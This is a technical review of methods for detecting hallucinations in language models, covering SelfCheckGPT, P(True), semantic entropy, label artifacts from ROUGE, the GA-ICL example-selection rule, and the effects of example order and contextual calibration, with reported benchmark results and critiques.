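| The footbridge opened in 1931. | 4 of 5 | 0.2 | True |
| Thomas Reid designed it. | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | False |
| It crosses the River Ware. | 5 of 5 | 0 | False, it crosses a canal |

At a cut-off of 0.5, the method catches the wrong designer. The model has no firm information about who designed the bridge, so it gives a different name almost every time. The method misses the wrong river because all the answers repeat the same mistake, perhaps one that was common in the training data. Taking 200 extra answers instead of five wouldn't help, since nearly all of them would name the same wrong river.

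Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote about people and other Wikipedia subjects. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. With 20 extra answers per passage, the prompted version scored 93.42 on finding the sentences with errors, and the encoder version scored 92.50. The best measure based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored 87.51.

These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. Guessing scores about 73 because about 73% of the sentences are wrong, so 93.42 is less impressive than it looks. In a harder test, where the detector had to find only the major errors and passages invented throughout were left out, the prompted version scored 53.19, against 29.72 for guessing.

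Manakul and colleagues then replaced the extra answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The score on the harder task rose from 53.19 to 65.26, which suggests that a real source is worth using when one is available. It also requires fewer calls to the model. A passage averages eight sentences, so checking it against a single document takes about eight calls, compared with about 160 for 20 extra answers.

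Repeated errors are a problem for other detectors as well as SelfCheckGPT. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separated errors that vary between samples from errors that stay the same. Existing detectors had AUROCs of up to about 0.90 on the varying errors, but all of them did much worse on the consistent ones. Trained detectors that use the model's internal activity also lost accuracy, though they generally did better on the consistent errors than methods without training.

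### Few-shot P(True) against semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used P(True) as a baseline for a method that also compares repeated answers. Their method samples ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. It then measures how spread out the groups are:

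$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

In the simplest version, $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is 0.90, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

For P(True), the prompt listed the sampled answers and asked about the most probable one. It also contained 20 demonstrations with correct labels, or fewer when 20 didn't fit. The results are averages over five question sets and six open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. None of the models saw a source passage.

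| Method | Labelled examples | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | none | 0.790 |
| P(True) | up to 20, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wording | none | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the model's internal activity | 400 per question set, for training | 0.687 |

In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, few-shot P(True) was barely better than an entropy measure that needs no labels and treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. They write that the demonstrations boosted P(True), but the averages don't include P(True) without demonstrations, so the size of the boost is unclear. P(True) also seemed to improve with model size, and they expected it to become more competitive on very capable models.

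Like SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy can miss errors that a model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues designed it only for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It can also flag correct answers. One model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, and the method treated these as different meanings.

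### When word overlap supplies the labels

All these AUROCs depend on labels marking which answers are wrong. Labeling thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a computer to compare each answer with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Its F1 score combines the share of the answer's words in that series with the share of the reference's words. *The Illusion of Progress* examined the usual rule that an answer scoring below 0.3 is a hallucination.

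One of its examples asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model answers correctly with a twelve-word sentence that ends in 1813. Only one of the twelve words matches the reference, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15, and the rule labels the answer a hallucination. In another example, the model answers "23 episodes" and the reference is "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the rule labels the wrong answer correct.

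ROUGE labels favor any detector that reacts to answer length. On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.934 with ROUGE labels, but 0.634 with labels from GPT-4o mini, which compared each answer's meaning with the reference. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's own words were, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729.

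GPT-4o mini's labels also contained errors. On 200 answers that people had labelled, its precision was 0.736 and its recall 0.957. ROUGE had the same recall but a precision of 0.401. The researchers chose these answers to focus on disagreements between the two methods, so the figures don't describe a typical set of answers.

The paper also compares "zero-shot" and "few-shot" results, but these terms describe the prompt used to answer the questions. The few-shot prompt contains five questions with short answers, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. It labels none of the answers as correct or incorrect, and the detectors don't use it to decide what counts as an error, so the comparison can't show whether examples help a detector.

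*The Illusion of Progress* shows how examples can raise a score without making the answers more accurate. Five examples raised Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open from 7.8% to 20.9% according to the ROUGE labels, but lowered it from 39.0% to 35.8% according to GPT-4o mini's labels. The examples evidently made the answers look more like the reference answers. The paper didn't test P(True) or SelfCheckGPT, so it is unknown how much ROUGE labels distort the scores of those two methods.

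### Results on newer models

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with labels from GPT-4o mini. One detector, self-evaluation, works like P(True). It prompts the model to judge whether its own output is true or false and uses the probabilities of the two labels. SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, is included here as a trained detector for comparison. These are the AUROCs on question answering and on RAGTruth, where the model has source material in its prompt.

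| Task and detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Questions: SelfCheckGPT, encoder version | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Questions: semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Questions: SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| RAGTruth: self-evaluation | 0.730 | 0.592 | 0.567 | 0.540 |
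| RAGTruth: SelfCheckGPT, encoder version | 0.713 | 0.606 | 0.679 | 0.700 |
| RAGTruth: semantic entropy | 0.513 | 0.603 | 0.612 | 0.579 |
| RAGTruth: SAPLMA | 0.780 | 0.703 | 0.734 | 0.764 |

In *OpenHalDet*, self-evaluation beat semantic entropy on question answering for all four models, the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues found. This could be because *OpenHalDet* used five samples instead of ten, or because some of its questions are multiple-choice or come with a passage. Newer models may also repeat their errors more consistently, though the benchmark doesn't test that.

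For three of the four models, self-evaluation scored 0.09 to 0.20 lower on RAGTruth than on questions, and on Qwen3 14B it was close to guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher on RAGTruth. Asking a model whether its answer is true therefore seems an unreliable way to find out whether a source supports that answer. The trained probe scored highest in every column, but its lead over self-evaluation on questions ranged from almost nothing to 0.094.

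*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of SelfCheckGPT with ten samples per question. On Llama 3.2 3B, its AUROC was 0.742 on NQ-Open and 0.859 on TriviaQA. The labels came from GPT-5 mini, which agreed with a panel of five people on 99 of 100 answers.

They then fine-tuned the models that write the answers, without changing the detector. The answers became only a few points more accurate, but SelfCheckGPT's AUROC rose by up to 14 points. Answer lengths also varied less after fine-tuning, which may make it easier to see when the answers differ in substance. Short-answer demonstrations in the answering prompt changed the length and style of the answers but did not make their lengths more consistent or improve detection. As in *The Illusion of Progress*, "few-shot" here refers to the answering prompt.

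These experiments mostly use small open models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't settle whether P(True) has become competitive on the most capable models, as Farquhar and colleagues expected. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tests an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and reports that it detected 58.2% of its own hallucinations when it reasoned step by step. That figure is a sensitivity, and flagging 58.2% of all answers at random would match it on average.

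### Judging one's own answers and another model's

A model might be better at judging its own answers because it has information about its own uncertainty that no other model has. But it might be worse, because whatever caused an error could also cause the model to miss it when checking. A direct test would have two models of similar ability judge both their own and each other's answers with the same few-shot prompt, then compare the verdicts with human labels. None of the experiments below does this, but several come close.

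Kadavath and colleagues had models of different sizes score one another's answers with P(True). Models of every size were better at sorting smaller models' answers into right and wrong. But small models probably make cruder mistakes, so the result may not depend on whether a model is checking its own answers. Manakul and colleagues compared ChatGPT and GPT-3 as checkers of GPT-3's passages, using four extra answers. ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, compared with 0.73 for GPT-3's. ChatGPT was the newer model, and they did not test either checker on passages that ChatGPT had written.

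Other researchers have trained models to predict whether an answer will be right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen having learned more of the correct answers.

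Any private information a model has about its own correctness may matter only where models differ. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's correctness from its own internal activity or from another model's. The two kinds of probe did about equally well overall. Where the models disagreed, probes trained on the model's own activity did better on factual questions but not on maths. An earlier experiment by Kadavath and colleagues fits this result. They trained two models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they could answer it. On the 650 trivia questions that only the first model got right, its average estimate was 0.463 and the second model's was 0.409.

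Evidence also suggests that models overlook their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same error either in a model's own output or in text from someone else, and measured how often the model failed to correct its own error despite being able to correct the external one. This blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' average by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognise many of these errors but didn't check for them unprompted. P(True) prompts the model to check its answer, so the blind spot may be smaller there.

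Models that grade answers also tend to favour their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. The comparison with other judges matters because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a model may give its own answers higher scores simply because they are better. A model that favours its own answers doesn't necessarily miss its own hallucinations, since it could rank its answer first and still flag an error in it.

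## GA-ICL: how the choice of two examples changes the verdicts

In the few-shot experiments so far, researchers picked the demonstrations in a single way, such as at random or from cases the model had misjudged. *Manifold-based Sampling for In-Context Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bodla, Bhatnagar and Yang, 2026) tests how much the choice matters by keeping the number of demonstrations at two and changing only the rule for picking them. On HaluEval's dialogue task, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, ranged from 14.7% to 72.0%. The highest accuracy came from the paper's own rule, GA-ICL, which is called MB-ICL in the first version of the paper.

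### Six rules for picking a pair

Every rule picks from a pool of labelled examples. Three of them search the pool again for each case:

- **Nearest neighbour** turns each text into a list of numbers by averaging the model's last-layer activity over all the tokens. It picks the two examples whose lists are most similar to the case's list.
- **BM25** picks the examples that share the most words with the case, giving rare words more weight. For the footbridge summary, "Harwick" would count for far more than "the".
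- **SA-ICL** retrieves similar examples and then arranges them in the order that makes the model most confident of a label.

The other three, as Bodla and colleagues describe them, don't look at the case at all, so every case should get the same pair:

- **Clustering** averages the lists of numbers for each label and picks the examples closest to the averages.
- **Perplexity** picks the examples whose text the model finds most predictable.
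- **GA-ICL** picks the examples closest to a learned prototype, a point that represents a label.

GA-ICL finds its prototypes in four steps:

1. The language model, whose weights stay frozen, reads every labelled example and produces the same list of numbers that the nearest-neighbour rule uses.
2. A small network with one linear layer converts each list into a shorter one.
3. Training adjusts this network and two prototypes, one for each label.
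4. The examples closest to a running average of the prototype become the demonstrations. After each batch of training data, the average keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the current prototype.

The training in step 3 has two goals. The first is to preserve the local structure of the data. Bodla and colleagues assume that the examples lie on a curved surface (a manifold) whose small patches are nearly flat. They give each pair of examples a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, which is high if the two lie close together on the same patch. If $d$ is the pair's distance after step 2, the training penalty is

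$$(2(1-s) - d)^2$$

Two examples with a similarity of 0.9 should therefore end up 0.2 apart, and two with a similarity of 0.1 should end up 1.8 apart.

The second goal is to move each example towards its own label's prototype and away from the other label's. (The paper's formula has its signs reversed, but with only two labels this would swap the prototypes.) The paper describes two prototypes but only one running average, so it's unclear whether the chosen pair always includes both labels.

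GA-ICL puts only two examples in the prompt, but it needs labels for the whole pool to choose them. It therefore doesn't offer the savings in annotation work that make few-shot prompting attractive.

### How much the scores vary

These are accuracies in percent on two of HaluEval's tasks, with GA-ICL at its original settings. SA-ICL is left out because its scores were mostly close to BM25's.

| Task and model | Nearest neighbour | Clustering | BM25 | Perplexity | GA-ICL |
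|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 49.9 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Dialogue: Llama 3 8B | 11.1 | 50.0 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Dialogue: Falcon3-3B | 5.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Dialogue: Mistral-7B | 59.7 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 52.0 | 69.6 |
| Dialogue: Vicuna-7B | 16.4 | 49.9 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Questions: Qwen3-4B | 12.7 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Questions: Llama 3 8B | 7.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 69.0 |
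| Questions: Falcon3-3B | 5.8 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Questions: Mistral-7B | 62.5 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| Questions: Vicuna-7B | 26.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

When clustering was used to choose the two examples, every model scored almost exactly 50%, probably because it gave every case the same verdict. Qwen3-4B scored 70.0% on dialogue with the pair chosen by perplexity. That pair, like the clustering pair, was presumably the same for every case, so a single bad pair can apparently make a moderately useful detector useless.

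Qwen3-32B, with eight times as many parameters, scored between 79.3% and 83.5%, depending on the selection rule. Bodla and colleagues tested only the more adaptive rules at this size, leaving out plain nearest neighbours, which produced the worst scores on the small models. The narrow range therefore doesn't prove that larger models are unaffected by a bad choice of examples.

### Scores far below 50%

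Falcon3-3B got only 5.9% of the dialogue cases right with nearest neighbours. If all its replies were readable verdicts, reversing them would give 94.1% accuracy, far above the 51% it reached with GA-ICL. It seems more likely that the two examples gave away the answer by pointing to the wrong verdict than that they made Falcon3-3B an excellent detector with reversed output.

The way HaluEval was built suggests how. If the right and hallucinated versions of an item are both in the pool, each is probably the other's nearest neighbour, because they share the same source and most of their words. They always have opposite labels, so a model that copied the label of the closest demonstration would almost always be wrong.

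Suppose the case is the footbridge article with the summary that adds "six weeks". Its nearest neighbour might be the same article with a summary that stops at "The repairs will begin in March", labelled sound. The two inputs are almost identical, so a model that judges by resemblance would call the case sound too.

This explanation is an inference, because Bodla and colleagues don't report the labels of the retrieved examples. Other work gives some support to both parts. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) looked at nearest neighbours in MultiNLI, a natural language inference collection that groups three hypotheses with each premise. A sentence's nearest neighbour was often from the same group.

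The evidence for copying comes from *Z-ICL*, in which Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) asked the models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX to classify product reviews as positive or negative. They included the test review itself among the demonstrations. When the demonstration gave that review the wrong label, GPT-J repeated the label 73.9% of the time and GPT-NeoX 81.7%.

This seems to conflict with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), which found that replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones lowers accuracy only marginally. Lyu and colleagues found much the same for randomly chosen demonstrations, but random labels hurt performance much more when the demonstrations were similar to the input being classified. With 16 similar demonstrations and random labels, one version of GPT-J scored 62.1% on the product reviews, compared with 73.2% without any demonstrations.

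To discourage copying, they then replaced each close neighbour with the sentence next to it in the original text and used synonyms for the labels, such as "good" in the demonstrations when the model had to answer "great" or "terrible". The score rose to 80.1%, even though the labels were still random.

The results on FEVER, a collection of factual claims, also fit the copying explanation. The demonstrations for FEVER came from a separate training set, and the nearest-neighbour rule worked about as well as the others. Qwen3-4B scored 72.2% with it and between 70.5% and 73.7% with the other rules.

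Other results are harder to explain by copying:

- BM25 should have retrieved the same opposite-label twins, because they share nearly all their words. Yet Qwen3-4B scored 70.0% on dialogue with BM25.
- The two versions of a summarization item share a whole article, so they should be very close neighbours. The nearest-neighbour scores on summaries were mostly around 50%, with a low of 39.9% for Mistral.
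- Mistral scored about 60% with nearest neighbours on both dialogue and questions.

The BM25 result is the most serious problem. It would make sense if the BM25 search had used a different pool or only part of each text, but the paper mentions neither.

Mistral's results could mean that some models copy less than others. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, measured copying in 17 models, using made-up words. In one of their prompts, "big" adds the ending "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". A demonstration shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", and the model has to complete "big many wug". A model that follows the definitions answers "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the endings from the closest example answers "wug-or-um".

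Six models strongly preferred the copied answer and eight strongly preferred the correct one. Size didn't explain the difference, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B didn't. Given that Qwen3-1.7B didn't copy, Qwen3-4B's 14.7% is more surprising if copying caused it. But the prompt in this test states the rule for finding the answer, whereas a hallucination detector has to compare two texts. A model may rely more on nearby labels when the judgement is hard.

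Some very low scores may also come from replies that the scoring program couldn't read. With the perplexity pair, Vicuna scored 0.0% on summaries. Giving the same verdict every time would have scored about 50%, so the program probably couldn't read Vicuna's replies and counted them all as wrong. The same could have happened to some of the nearest-neighbour replies. Anyone with the original outputs could find the cause by counting the unreadable replies and checking the labels of the retrieved examples.

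### How much better GA-ICL is

GA-ICL had the highest score in 15 of the 17 HaluEval comparisons, counting a sixth model, GPT-Neo-2.7B. In 8 of those 15, the winning score was only 51% or 52%. We can learn little about the rule from these 8 wins, because the detector was barely better than guessing whichever pair of examples it was given.

Mistral showed the clearest gains. GA-ICL raised its accuracy from 59.7% with the next best rule to 69.6% on dialogue, and from 57.2% to 63.2% on summaries. But on questions, Mistral scored 53.0% with GA-ICL and 66.0% with BM25. Bodla and colleagues then tuned the settings for models where GA-ICL had trailed other methods, and the revised paper uses a better prototype size for Mistral on questions. Tuning a method only where it loses tends to exaggerate its advantage. HaluEval also has no separate training and test sets, so the tuning may have used the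 test cases.

Each score comes from a single run. Running the same prompt again should give the same result, because the models always picked their most probable answer. But the same rule would pick a different pair of examples from a different pool, and a single run doesn't show how much that would change the score. It could change a lot, given how much the scores differed between the fixed pairs.

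Some pairs of demonstrations may have raised accuracy by drawing attention to the length of HaluEval's hallucinated answers, a cue that would help much less with natural errors. Bodla and colleagues didn't test on any collection of natural errors, such as RAGTruth. Their main comparison doesn't include zero-shot prompts either, so it can't show whether two well-chosen demonstrations are better than none.

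They also varied the number of demonstrations for Qwen3-4B and Falcon3-3B. On both dialogue and questions, accuracy rose up to about ten demonstrations and then levelled off, so two may be too few to show what few-shot prompting can do on HaluEval. This matches the general pattern in the survey by Luo and colleagues, where each extra demonstration tends to help less than the one before. The survey also reports that extra demonstrations improve classification less than text generation.

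Bodla and colleagues say that GA-ICL performs comparably to fine-tuning. They compared the two on Vicuna-7B:

| Method | Training memory | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 4-bit weights | 24 GB | 2.6 hours | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning, 8-bit weights | 40 GB | 3.6 hours | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning, 16-bit weights | 72 GB | 4.1 hours | 0.73 |
| GA-ICL | 0.64 GB | 3.4 hours | 0.71 |

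GA-ICL saves a lot of memory, but it took longer to train than the fine-tuned version that needed the fewest resources. The paper doesn't name the dataset for this comparison, but it was probably FEVER, where Vicuna scored 71.1% with GA-ICL, compared with only 51.0% to 56.3% on HaluEval. The FEVER prompt contains a claim and no evidence, so the model has to judge whether the claim is true from what it learned in training. Even if GA-ICL matches a fine-tuned model on FEVER, it may not match one at checking text against a source.

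The fine-tuning also trained only small matrices added to the last three to five layers. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's questions, perhaps by relying on answer length. With GA-ICL, the best accuracy there among the six small models was 70.5%.

### When similar examples help

The nearest-neighbour rule became popular through tasks where copying an example's answer is less of a danger. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) tested GPT-3 on 100 Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset. GPT-3 answered 46% correctly when the demonstrations were the ten most similar questions, and 31% when they were the ten least similar. A similar question can show what kind of answer to give, and copying its answer would usually be an obvious mistake, whereas a copied answer is always plausible when there are only two labels.

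Whether similar examples help a classifier may therefore depend on how often they share the case's label. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) provides some evidence from deception detection, where a model has to tell truthful statements from lies. Similar examples worked better than random ones overall, raising GPT-4o's F1 by an average of 7.18 points. In two of the datasets, about five of the ten retrieved examples had the same label as the case, no more than expected by chance if the labels are balanced. For fake reviews in a third dataset, about 7.1 of the ten were also fake, which the paper gives as the reason for a substantial improvement there. If HaluEval's nearest neighbours really are opposite-label twins, they would make the classifier less accurate.

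Similar examples did worse than random ones in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), where models had to separate subjective sentences from objective ones. GPT-4o mini had a macro F1 of 0.76 with random examples and 0.70 with similar ones. The paper suggests that more varied examples help a model generalize.

Even with a single demonstration, the label can affect the results. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested one-shot prompts on natural language inference, the task closest to checking a claim against a document. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 did best on all three datasets when the demonstration was labelled as entailment, but Mistral didn't follow this pattern. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) also found that the performance of a selection rule depends on the model, so a rule that suits one detector may need retesting after the model is upgraded.

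The tendency to copy can also come from training. *Contrast Matters* (2026) fine-tuned models on prompts that contained examples. Training with only similar examples led to more blind copying than training with a contrasting mix.

### Retrieved examples in fact checking

Retrieved demonstrations seem to make little difference in systems that check claims against evidence. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) describes a system that breaks a complex claim into simple facts, finds evidence for each and asks GPT-3.5 for a verdict. For each fact, it also retrieves one similar example from the training data. The paper reports the system's accuracy with parts removed one at a time, tested on HOVER, a set of claims that need evidence from several places.

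| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system, with a retrieved demonstration | 78.87% |
| Fixed demonstrations | 78.35% |
| No demonstrations | 78.20% |
| No evidence, but with a retrieved demonstration | 77.35% |
| Claims not broken into simple facts | 77.04% |

The retrieved demonstration added 0.67 points over having none. With 4,000 test claims, each score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Breaking the claims into individual facts helped more. The paper also found that one or two demonstrations per fact were enough, compared with about ten for GA-ICL. This is probably because judging a simple fact with its evidence beside it requires less explanation than judging a full reply in a conversation.

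Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rely more heavily on similar examples in *Retrieval Augmented Fact Verification by Synthesizing Contrastive Arguments*. Their system retrieves up to ten labelled claims that have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the one being checked. The model sees an argument for and an argument against each claim before giving a verdict. With GPT-3.5, the system reached an F1 of 0.420 on LIAR, which sorts claims into six grades of truth. The best earlier method reached 0.375.

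The gain can't be credited to the demonstrations, because the new system also changed the evidence search and added the arguments. Yue and colleagues didn't test fixed examples in place of the retrieved ones, and they leave the robustness of their example retrieval for future work. A minimum similarity of 0.5 keeps out unrelated claims but not near-duplicates with the opposite label. To keep those out, a developer would have to exclude examples that are too similar to the case, or at least any that come from the same original item.

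A developer who has no labelled pool to search can have a language model write the demonstrations. Allen, Polat and Groth (2024), in *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, tried this in a hallucination detection competition, where their system came fourth in one track and sixth in the other. Their zero-shot prompts were more accurate than few-shot prompts with the generated examples.

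## Permutation and calibration experiments: how the order of examples changes the verdicts

GA-ICL and competing methods change which examples go into the prompt. The order of the examples can matter too, even though it adds no information. In the footbridge prompt, the museum pair (SUPPORTED) comes before the bakery pair (UNSUPPORTED). Swapping them would leave the rule and the examples unchanged, so the verdict on the six weeks should stay the same. Experiments in 2021 found that reordering examples could make a good classifier barely better than guessing. The experiments mostly used tasks such as labelling the sentiment of film reviews, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for hallucination detection.

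### The experiments of 2021

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences to label positive or negative. They drew ten random sets of four labelled sentences and ran each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. With only two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

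Two biases explain much of this. GPT-3 favoured the label that was more common in the prompt (majority-label bias) and the label that appeared near the end (recency bias). Zhao and colleagues separated the two by varying the pattern of labels in the prompt and counting GPT-3's answers on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. When two positive examples came before two negative ones, GPT-3 strongly favoured "Negative". When three positive examples came before one negative example, nearly 90% of its answers were "Negative", so recency bias outweighed majority-label bias.

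Recency bias would act like a change of cut-off in a hallucination detector. The footbridge prompt ends with UNSUPPORTED, which should make the detector flag more summaries, catching more hallucinations but raising more false alarms. Ending with the museum pair should do the opposite.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that the best pattern of labels changed from model to model, so developers can't simply learn which label to put last. The study took four SST-2 examples, two of each label, and ran all 24 orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders scored above 85% and others about 50%, and most of the bad ones made the model give nearly every sentence the same label. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% on the next size down. The rankings of the orders on the 2.7-billion and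 175-billion versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

Lu and colleagues also tested RTE, a textual entailment dataset whose task is closer to hallucination detection. Always choosing the more common label would score 52.7% on it. The four GPT-2 models averaged between 48.8% and 55.0%, and their scores varied little between sets of examples. Their verdicts could still have changed with the order of the examples. If one order made a model always answer "yes" and another made it always answer "no", the model would score about 50% both times, even though its verdict changed on every case.

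They also found a way to choose an order without more labelled data. The model generates new inputs in the style of the demonstrations, and they score each order by how evenly the model's predicted labels are spread across those inputs. This method improved accuracy by a relative 13% on average across eleven tasks. On RTE, the five smaller models gained between 0.3 and 3.3 points.

### Contextual calibration

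Zhao and colleagues tried to correct the bias instead of searching for a better order. Their method, contextual calibration, replaces the case with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and keeps the rest of the prompt. Any preference for one label on this input should come from the prompt and the model's habits. The method divides the probability of each label $\ell$ on a real case, $p(\ell)$, by its probability on the content-free input, $p_{\text{cf}}(\ell)$, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

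$$q(\ell) = \frac{p(\ell)/p_{\text{cf}}(\ell)}{\sum_{k} p(k)/p_{\text{cf}}(k)}$$

Suppose the detector gives these probabilities:

| | SUPPORTED | UNSUPPORTED |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Footbridge summary | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Summary divided by content-free input | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The verdict flips from SUPPORTED to UNSUPPORTED. The summary looked fairly well supported, but less so than an input with nothing in it.

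With two labels, calibration is the same as moving the cut-off. The detector passes a summary only if its original probability of SUPPORTED is above 0.7. This doesn't change how a given prompt ranks the summaries, so the AUROC stays the same. Calibration helps when a prompt ranks summaries well but the cut-off is in the wrong place, as with detector B in the earlier example. Zhao and colleagues show one such prompt for SST-2, where moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

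With eight examples, calibration raised the small GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 from 54.0% to 82.0%. The results were less consistent on RTE and on CB, another entailment dataset. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over five random sets of examples, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Dataset and GPT-3 size | Examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, 2.7 billion | 4 | 44.0 (1.4) | 54.5 (4.7) |
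| RTE, 175 billion | 4 | 58.7 (11.9) | 60.4 (8.1) |
| RTE, 175 billion | 8 | 66.2 (5.8) | 65.5 (2.5) |
| CB, 2.7 billion | 4 | 43.5 (11.9) | 54.2 (4.7) |
| CB, 175 billion | 4 | 45.2 (19.4) | 60.7 (6.7) |
| CB, 175 billion | 8 | 59.6 (11.3) | 65.0 (7.9) |

The small model's ten-point gain on RTE only raised its score to about what always choosing the more common label would achieve. Each set also contained different examples in an arbitrary order, so the deviations combine the effects of selection and order.

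The method assumes that the labels should be equally likely for a content-free input. That is reasonable for sentiment, since "N/A" is neither praise nor criticism, but doubtful for support. If "N/A" replaces both the document and the summary, the summary repeats the document exactly, and SUPPORTED is arguably the right answer. If it replaces only the summary, there is no claim to flag. If a detector gave SUPPORTED a probability of 0.7 in either case, calibration would raise the cut-off for that label without good reason, and the detector would then flag too many sound summaries.

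The choice of content-free text also affects accuracy. With one SST-2 example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the content-free text was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man." Zhao and colleagues averaged over three content-free inputs in their main experiments. Calibration also requires access to label probabilities, and it fits poorly with detectors that write out their reasoning first, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the detector gives it.

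Calibration can also lower accuracy. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models*, tested it with random examples on newer models. It raised BLOOM's average accuracy at sorting questions by type from 47.9% to 66.8%, but lowered the largest LLaMA model's average from 66.2% to 54.0% on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Accuracy still varied widely across the 24 orders after calibration, as Lu and colleagues also found. A bad order may therefore do more than shift the cut-off, or the content-free input may measure the shift badly.

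Ma and colleagues instead used the content-free input to choose a prompt. They built the prompt one example at a time, adding whichever example brought the model closest to an even split between the labels. On RTE, the task most like hallucination detection, this made little difference: BLOOM's accuracy was 63.0%, compared with an average of 62.4% over all the candidate prompts.

Later methods estimate the bias from more realistic text. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), one uses random words from the task's own texts, but both this method and the earlier one can misjudge the bias when inputs have several sentences. Batch calibration tries to address this by estimating the bias from a batch of real cases. This could make a detector less accurate if only 5% of the batch is hallucinated, since a strong leaning towards SUPPORTED would then be correct.

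### The gap in hallucination detection

Few-shot experiments on hallucination detection have tended not to vary the order of examples. In their competition entry, Allen and colleagues varied the number of examples, the randomness of the replies and the number of verdicts per case, and removed parts of the prompt one at a time, but did not reorder the examples. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, the 2026 comparison on natural language inference, lists order as a factor it did not examine. The SA-ICL rule that Bodla and colleagues tested both chooses and orders the examples, so its scores don't isolate the effect of order.

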